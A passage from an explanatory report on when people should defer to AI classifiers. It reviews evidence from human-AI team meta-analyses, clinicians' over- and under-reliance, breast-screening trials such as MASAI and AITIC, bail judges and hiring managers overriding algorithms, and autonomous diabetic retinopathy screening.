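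A follow-up two years later makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results, and plan to keep updating the analysis. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. Both analyses measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

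| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores are normally distributed, −0.35 means that the average result for people with AI is at about the 36th percentile of results for the better party alone.

The second row matters most for deference but has less evidence behind it. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI's performance on its own. Removing the most unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the side that scores higher in a small experiment may owe part of its lead to luck. The experiments also measured very different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. Accounting for these problems probably wouldn't turn the average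 loss into a gain, but the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment, where dividing the statements worked better than having people check all of them. We can't tell from the meta-analysis whether dividing the work caused the improvement, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

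In these experiments, reviewers who were less accurate than the classifier usually did better with its verdicts than without them, but worse than if they had accepted every verdict.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People who check AI verdicts can over-rely on the AI, accepting a wrong verdict that they would have corrected without its influence. They can also under-rely on it, rejecting a correct verdict in favour of their own mistake. In the formula for the value of a check, over-reliance lowers the share of errors corrected, and under-reliance raises the share of correct verdicts spoiled. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several causes, including a system that seems authoritative, advice that users don't understand, and a loss of vigilance after a long run of accurate answers.

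Researchers study over-reliance by comparing what clinicians do when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong, sometimes by planting errors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, 13 of which made this comparison. Most of the 13 found that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate. Still, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and wrong advice usually left them less confident in their decisions.

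Experience gave reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice. Two studies found that experts were less likely than others to follow it, and a third found the same for clinicians with more confidence in themselves. But the same independence can make experts less willing to accept good advice. In four studies, experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, although seven others found no clear pattern. There was also no consistent link between experience and overall benefit from AI. Nine studies found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts.

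A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that senior staff will catch the AI's errors. It also shouldn't judge their scepticism good or bad without knowing how accurate the AI is.

The court study measured over-reliance by comparing students who saw a wrong recommendation with students who judged the same case unaided. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on nearly every requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students judged correctly. The assistant still raised accuracy because students gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

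Under-reliance is easiest to see when the AI makes no mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung and can make it collapse. CT scans had confirmed every diagnosis, so this study had an independent ground truth. The doctors first judged each X-ray without AI, then saw it again with the output of a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen only cases that the system got right.

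Five of the X-rays showed a small pneumothorax that was easy to miss, and doctors answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times on these. After the AI correctly marked the pneumothorax, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of the 339 cases (62%), but not in the other 128.

Not all of those 128 responses were rejections of the AI. The second question was about ordering a scan, and a doctor who accepted the diagnosis might have seen no need for one. About 30% of all responses in the study were inconsistent in some way, for example when a doctor diagnosed a pneumothorax and then said that the AI had made a scan unnecessary. The true rejection rate was therefore probably below 38%. Because the AI was always right, the study also can't show how many unnecessary scans false alarms would cause.

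A scan settles the question, so ordering one after an alert is sensible even if the doctor thinks the AI is probably wrong. Under-reliance is therefore harder to excuse here than when a reviewer can only accept or override the verdict.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often add explanations hoping that users will accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive would lead users to accept more of both.

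Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations increased the harm from wrong advice by making it more convincing to clinicians. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as good explanations should. Explanations of a particular verdict seem to help more than general descriptions of how the system works, though few studies have compared them.

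Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help outperformed people working alone by a larger margin when the AI gave an explanation. This may simply be because people accepted more of the AI's advice. If the AI is usually right, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

Whether the user can check an explanation may matter most. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, while explanations that pointed to evidence the user could verify reduced over-reliance. They designed their assistant on this principle but did not test it against a version without citations. A reviewer given a link to a page of a court file can confirm a fact there, but a reviewer given an account of why a tissue sample looks malignant can usually only return to the same image,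 where she may see what the account describes because she has just read it.

A stated probability is another kind of explanation, and its effects also vary. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made those diagnoses worse when the AI was highly certain, perhaps because clinicians stopped checking. The lay fact-checkers made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to confident probabilities. A laboratory can't predict from the display alone which way its reviewers will err, so it needs to test them on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

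## Screening trials in which AI replaces some human readings

Most of the experiments described so far used old or invented cases, so a reader's mistake harmed nobody. Breast screening provides evidence from real patients. Researchers in several countries have let AI replace some of the radiologists' readings, or measured what would happen if it did, and then counted the cancers. Deciding whether to recall a woman for further tests is a coarser judgement than naming a tumour's subtype. But a programme that accepts an AI's all-clear without anyone looking at the scan is deferring to the AI for thousands of women.

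### Why breast screening is a strong test

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

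Researchers can check the readers' decisions in two ways. If a reader recalls a woman and the further tests look suspicious, a biopsy settles the question. Women with a clear result don't get a biopsy, which would normally hide the missed cancers (the partial-verification problem), but cancer registries record later diagnoses. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Counting these gives an estimate of sensitivity:

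sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The German programme finds about 70% of cancers at screening despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

An interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. Counting interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing cancers that readers miss at one screening and find at the next. Even so, neither the AI nor the radiologists can influence this outcome by their opinion of the scan, and interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at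 screening.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level.

In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew each scan's score. On scans that scored 8 or more, they first read the image unaided and then turned on marks highlighting suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

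The screening results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, and the interval cancers from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
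| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, whereas removing most second readings should have lowered it by about 0.4 per 1,000 if the AI had contributed nothing.

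A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The programme deferred to the AI only on whether a scan needed a second reader. In a news release reproduced in McDonald's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final report, says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

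The trial also can't show which part of the AI's help mattered. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the radiologists, making them less likely to recall low-risk women and more likely to recall high-risk ones. The researchers used this influence on purpose, although the same kind of influence causes over-reliance when the AI is wrong. They saw no sign of harm from it, but they warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists start to see the AI as safe.

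Radiologists may also have needed time to learn to use the AI. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists came to trust the AI more as they saw the results of their recalls, although chance could explain some of the increase.

### Where the radiologists' reading mattered

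Lång and colleagues counted the cancers at each level of risk among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 (low risk) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 (high) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the low-risk scans, the programme would have missed at most 6 of the 244 cancers it found and saved about two-thirds of the remaining reading. It might have missed fewer, because some women came back because of a lump or another symptom they had reported. But each low-risk scan had only one reader, who knew the AI's risk score. Two readers who didn't know the score might have found more than six cancers in these scans.

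The radiologists made much more difference to the high-risk scans. They recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 2,875 would have added about 2,460 women, nearly all of them healthy.

The case for a human check is weaker for the highest scores. The AI put 490 women's scans in its extra-high-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. If the clinic had recalled all 490 automatically, at least 28% would have had cancer, slightly more than the 25% among women recalled after standard double reading. The radiologists still spared about 300 women a recall, though some of those women may have had a cancer that appeared later.

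### What "non-inferior" means

A non-inferiority trial sets a limit in advance on how much worse the new method may be, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The new method passes only if the data rule out a difference worse than that limit.

MASAI's limit was 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading, which at the control group's rate would be about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The researchers chose this limit by weighing interval cancers against the reading that AI would save. Statistics alone can't settle that trade-off, and someone who cared less about radiologists' time could reasonably have chosen a stricter limit.

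The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20, the limit for a 20% increase. It would have failed with a limit of 15%. The result rules out an increase of more than about 18%, or 17 extra interval cancers in a group of this size.

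The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The news release nonetheless presented the 12% drop as an effect of the AI. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues did not formally test these differences.

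### AITIC: leaving low-risk scans unread

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on AITIC, a Spanish trial of 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. AITIC used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, but its strategy, unlike MASAI's, treated scans that scored 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

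AITIC had a paired design. The registration, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, describes a single group of women whose scans all had double reading both with and without the software. None of the women therefore depended on the AI alone, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if they had relied on it.

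The AI strategy would have needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives the numbers needed to compare the two strategies case by case:

| | Standard reading found it | Standard reading missed it | Total |
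|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI strategy found it | 174 | 54 | 228 |
| AI strategy missed it | 24 | unknown | |
| Total | 198 | | |

McNemar's test on the 54-to-24 split gives a statistic of 11.5, so the AI strategy's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Recalls rose too, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. The researchers had set the limit for non-inferiority beforehand at a relative increase of 5%, and the actual increase was 14.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the data show that the AI strategy was worse on recalls by more than the researchers had agreed to tolerate. About 220 more women would have come back for tests, 30 of whom had cancer. A programme might accept the increase even though it exceeded the limit, because the yield is roughly the same as for an ordinary recall in Córdoba, where about one recalled woman in eight has cancer.

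### The cancers in the unread scans

Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in the 19,917 scans that the AI rated low-risk. The other 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

The gain in detection therefore came entirely from the scans that people read with AI support, which contained all 54 extra cancers. If the programme had kept that support but also had two radiologists read the low-risk scans that went unread, it would have found the 11 cancers missed there, for a total of 239 instead of 228. This would have taken 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer.

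The ordinary double reading found all 11 cancers, so these women were diagnosed on time. But the cancers were hard to see. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), only one of the two radiologists noticed the cancer in 91% of these cases (10 of 11). A single radiologist reading the low-risk scans would therefore have found about six of them on average. This compromise, similar to MASAI's arrangement, would have cut reading by about a third instead of nearly two-thirds.

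The company also compares the 11 cancers missed with Transpara to the 54 missed without it. This is unfair to standard reading, because the 54 include every cancer that standard reading missed and the AI strategy found, while the 11 include only those in unread scans. Counted the same way as the 54, the AI strategy missed 24.

The type of scan made a large difference. Nearly half of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, and 9 of the 11 cancers were in these scans. Given the reduction in reading for each type, about 9,100 tomosynthesis scans and 10,800 ordinary mammograms would have gone unread. That is about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 unread mammograms. The mammogram figure is close to the one in 5,000 from MASAI, a trial in a different country that used only ordinary mammograms, but the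 two figures together are based on just eight cancers. For tomosynthesis, the AI strategy reduced reading but left detection and recalls about the same.

AITIC's design could not compare interval cancers between the two strategies. If the AI strategy missed a cancer that standard reading caught, the woman had treatment, so the cancer could not appear later. Any interval cancer in the trial was therefore one that both strategies missed. This doesn't bias the comparison of how many cancers each strategy found, but it means that nobody knows how many interval cancers would follow if a programme really stopped having people read the lower-risk scans. Nor does anyone know how the remaining readers would behave after months of seeing only the riskier scans.

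One of AITIC's five authors, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, has worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) lists the company as his affiliation. Cancer was diagnosed by biopsy, so this connection is unlikely to have affected the counts, but it is a reason to want a replication by a team with no ties to the company. In MASAI, ScreenPoint provided technical support, while Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial. Hernström and colleagues declare no financial ties to the company.

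### AI as second reader and as sole reader

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's score before they decided, so the AI was not an independent second reader. An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the AI in that role. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Karin Dembrower and colleagues ran another company's software, Lunit's Insight, on the scans of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If either of them or the AI flagged it, two radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman.

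The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI together found 261 (about 4% more), and the AI alone found 246. Even when the AI read alone, people at the consensus meeting made the final decision on every scan it flagged, so it was the sole reader only for the women it cleared.

The main designs differ as follows:

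| Trial | What the AI does | Who actually read a scan the AI cleared | Can it compare interval cancers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chooses one or two readers and marks suspicious areas | One or two radiologists | Yes |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Acts as second reader or sole reader | Two radiologists | No |
| AITIC | Clears low-risk scans and supports the readers of the rest | Two radiologists | No |

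MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can drop most second readings when radiologists have this kind of support. The evidence for AI as an independent second reader is also good, but it covers only detection. ScreenTrustCAD and AITIC show that few cancers would be missed at the screening itself if AI were the sole reader, but neither trial cleared any woman on the AI's reading alone. AITIC's more limited version, a form of selective automation in which the AI clears only the scans it rates as lowest risk, is less risky than letting it clear any scan.

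In comments quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme leaves scans unread by humans. Radiologists notice blurred or badly positioned scans as they read them, so without a radiologist something else would have to catch these problems. The maker's certification covers Transpara only as an aid to a physician.

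AI can also be used to check cases that human readers have cleared. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024), selected the 6.9% of women with the highest AI scores among those whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. It then randomly assigned these women to be offered an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that in the final results, from December 2026, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower with MRI. Because the AI had selected both groups, the difference measures the benefit of MRI for these women, not how much better the AI is than another way of choosing them. The design does settle disagreements between the AI and the radiologists with new evidence instead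 of another reading of the same mammogram.

### Does AI find cancers that didn't need finding?

Overdiagnosis is the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused symptoms, and it leads to treatment that does only harm. When MASAI's first results appeared, commentators in *The Lancet Oncology* worried about the increased detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. They asked whether AI can tell which tumours are likely to grow and spread (medwireNews, 2023).

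The final counts partly answer them. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Twelve of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and each group had three low-grade cancers of the main in situ type. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which older detection software found 34% more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. Earlier detection would produce such cancers, but slow-growing cancers that never needed treatment would look much the same. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. In AITIC, the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more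 invasive ones.

Interval cancers don't resolve the question either. Random assignment should have given MASAI's two groups about the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, because the 76 extra cancers found at screening came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 must reflect either cancers still undiagnosed in the control group or cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The AI group's higher sensitivity can't distinguish these possibilities, since an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as a dangerous one. The next round of screening could, because the control group should have more cancers at that round if the AI mostly found cancers early.

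### One product and a few places

MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of one company's software, and MASAI used one model of mammography machine, so their results may not hold for other products. ScreenTrustCAD's similar results with a rival product partly address this concern, as does a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. In that study, a newer version of the MASAI and AITIC software had a 92.8% chance of scoring a scan with cancer above one without. Two other commercial products had reached 92.8% and 92.1% on Norwegian data. But products that rank scans equally well overall can still differ in how many cancers they leave in the low-risk group, which is the number that matters when no human reads those scans.

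In the same study, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. An update may therefore help to sort the cancers that radiologists already find but do little about those they miss. Lång and colleagues plan to keep MASAI's scans so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes.

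Results from Sweden may not hold elsewhere. Without AI, Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, while those in Córdoba recalled nearly 5%. The same version of the software left false alarms almost unchanged in Sweden but raised them in Spain, so a programme that buys MASAI's software can't assume it will get MASAI's recall rate. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace.

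The radiologists' experience also matters. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. A programme with less experienced staff would rely on a weaker single reader. The trial also did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI works equally well for different racial or ethnic groups, although Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the population invited has an immigrant background.

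The European panel cites two studies from other countries that also found increases in cancer detection with AI, of 17% and 18%. They are weaker evidence because they did not use random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study at 12 sites, grouped scans by whether their radiologists had used the AI.

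England began a much larger test in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Thirty sites will test whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). ScienceBlog mentions further randomised trials in Norway and Australia. The English trial should show whether the Swedish results hold in a different health service, but because one person will still read each scan, it won't measure how many interval cancers follow when no person reads the scans.

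## Records of classifiers in use

Radiologists in the screening trials followed a protocol and researchers counted the cancers, but professionals in ordinary work overrule algorithms for their own reasons, and often nobody learns who was right. A few courts, employers and health services have kept records good enough to show whether the overrides helped.

### Bail judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to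 release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Predicting misconduct is a coarser task than fine-grained classification, but it is easier to score than most professional decisions. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released people at the same rate as the algorithm but saw more misconduct made worse release decisions than the algorithm.

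A judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so no one can observe whether they would have. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 120 of them (15%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 800, including 700 of the same people, 90 of whom committed misconduct. The judge jailed the other 100. The algorithm's rate would be 11% (90 of 800) if none of those 100 would have committed misconduct and 24% (190 of 800) if all of them would have, so it could be much better or much worse than the judge. Angelova and colleagues calculated this kind of best and worst case from the real data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

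They narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released about 70% of them and others more than 95%. The method had three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a given risk score. For each judge, plot the share she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
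2. Draw a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved, including the people who were in jail.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that a lenient judge isn't marked down for being lenient.

By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 97%. The results depend on extending the line correctly. Under a more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges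 still did worse than the algorithm.

The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, and an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate. But more defendants would have committed misconduct, nearly 15 in every 100 instead of about 13, because the judges released only 83% of them.

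### The judges who improved on the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was more than luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for the court to identify the good ones reliably, so the researchers had to use a looser grouping to compare stronger and weaker judges.

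The stronger judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but neither years of experience nor any other background made a clear difference.

The stronger judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

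Meehl warned that people too often think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had private information but used it badly. A court that can't identify its best judges could still tell all of them which facts justify an override, and the study suggests training of this kind.

Judges may also follow or overrule an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found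 that a lenient one raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Reviewers may therefore agree with a classifier often only because agreeing is safer for them.

### Hiring managers

Employers also have missing outcomes, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

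The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. Managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. The researchers measured success by how long workers stayed, which matters because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. People hired by a manager one standard deviation above average in exceptions stayed 6–7% less time, or about a week less for a typical worker. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

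One objection is that managers who made many exceptions may have had weak green applicants that month. Another is that they may have offered green applicants the job and been turned down, since the data did not include job offers. The researchers tested the first objection by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red one did. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference small enough to be chance. To test the second objection, the researchers looked at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held. Exceptions were also no more productive while they stayed.

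The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer. It is good evidence that the firms allowed too many exceptions, but it doesn't show that they should have allowed none.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

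A Spanish eye-screening programme comes closer to fine-grained classification. Family doctors there graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to its blood vessels that can cause blindness, with proposals from an AI called NaIA-RD. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports on 328 cases that the AI had proposed referring and the family doctor had judged too mild to refer. An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier verdicts regraded these cases and would have referred 306 of them (93%).

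Overrides in the other direction did little better. Among 22,962 screenings, doctors referred 180 patients whom the AI had not proposed to refer. The next stage of screening found no retinopathy in 150 of them and moderate or severe disease in three, and an ophthalmologist who reviewed the one severe case found no sign of disease in the images. The 93% figure suggests that these doctors should have let most of the referrals stand, but it is not the AI's accuracy, because the researchers chose difficult cases for the first comparison and the ophthalmologist was giving another opinion on the same photographs.

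### Eye screening without a specialist

Some eye-screening systems give a result that no expert checks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs to see a specialist.

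The authorisation rested on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 American primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, covering more than twice the area, along with a scan that measures swelling in the retina. Human graders at a specialist reading centre assessed these images, which gave them much better evidence than the software had.

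The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where the graders had only the same photographs as the software. The harder standard and less skilled photography probably each explain part of the drop.

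The scan found 19 patients with swelling at the centre of the retina. The software flagged 16 of them for referral, while the reading centre's graders recognised the swelling in only 6 from photographs. This difference would not have shown up in a study that used those photographs as its only standard.

More recent records come from much larger programmes. A Google system called ARDA has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India, and *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a continuing check on it. About once a quarter, the team randomly selected roughly 400 of all the images ARDA had processed, whatever its verdict, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. Among the 4,537 patients sampled from the main hospital group, ARDA's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It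 graded a few severe cases too low, but they were still referred because it had called them moderate.

Random sampling avoids the partial-verification problem, but two features still make the system look more accurate than it is. The team treated the opinion of people looking at the same photograph as the right answer, and it dropped images on which the three graders could not agree, which are probably the ones the software is most likely to get wrong. At some sites, an ophthalmologist also examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely. Only the diabetes clinics relied on just the photograph and ARDA.

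Many patients examined with AI cameras get no decision. The Mass General Brigham health system in Boston installed the cameras in 20 clinics over three years and has done just over 4,000 examinations. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that 18% were positive and that the camera got a good enough picture to reach a decision in 72% of examinations. In the pivotal trial the latter figure was 96%, but staff retook photographs up to five times and used drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of patients, and a busy clinic may do less. The Boston figures don't include the camera's accuracy.

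| | Patients | Who or what supplied the right answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | No usable result |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IDx-DR, pivotal trial | 819 | Reading centre with better images | 87.2% | 90.7% | 3.9% |
| ARDA, India (severe disease) | 4,537 | Three ophthalmologists, same images | 97.0% | 96.4% | 20.9% |
| AI cameras, Boston | about 4,000 | Nobody | unknown | unknown | 28% |

Sensitivity also depends on which definition of disease a study uses. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reviews a test of IDx-DR in routine Dutch care, in which three retinal specialists graded the images by two published scales. The review reports that, for the same patients and software, sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other.

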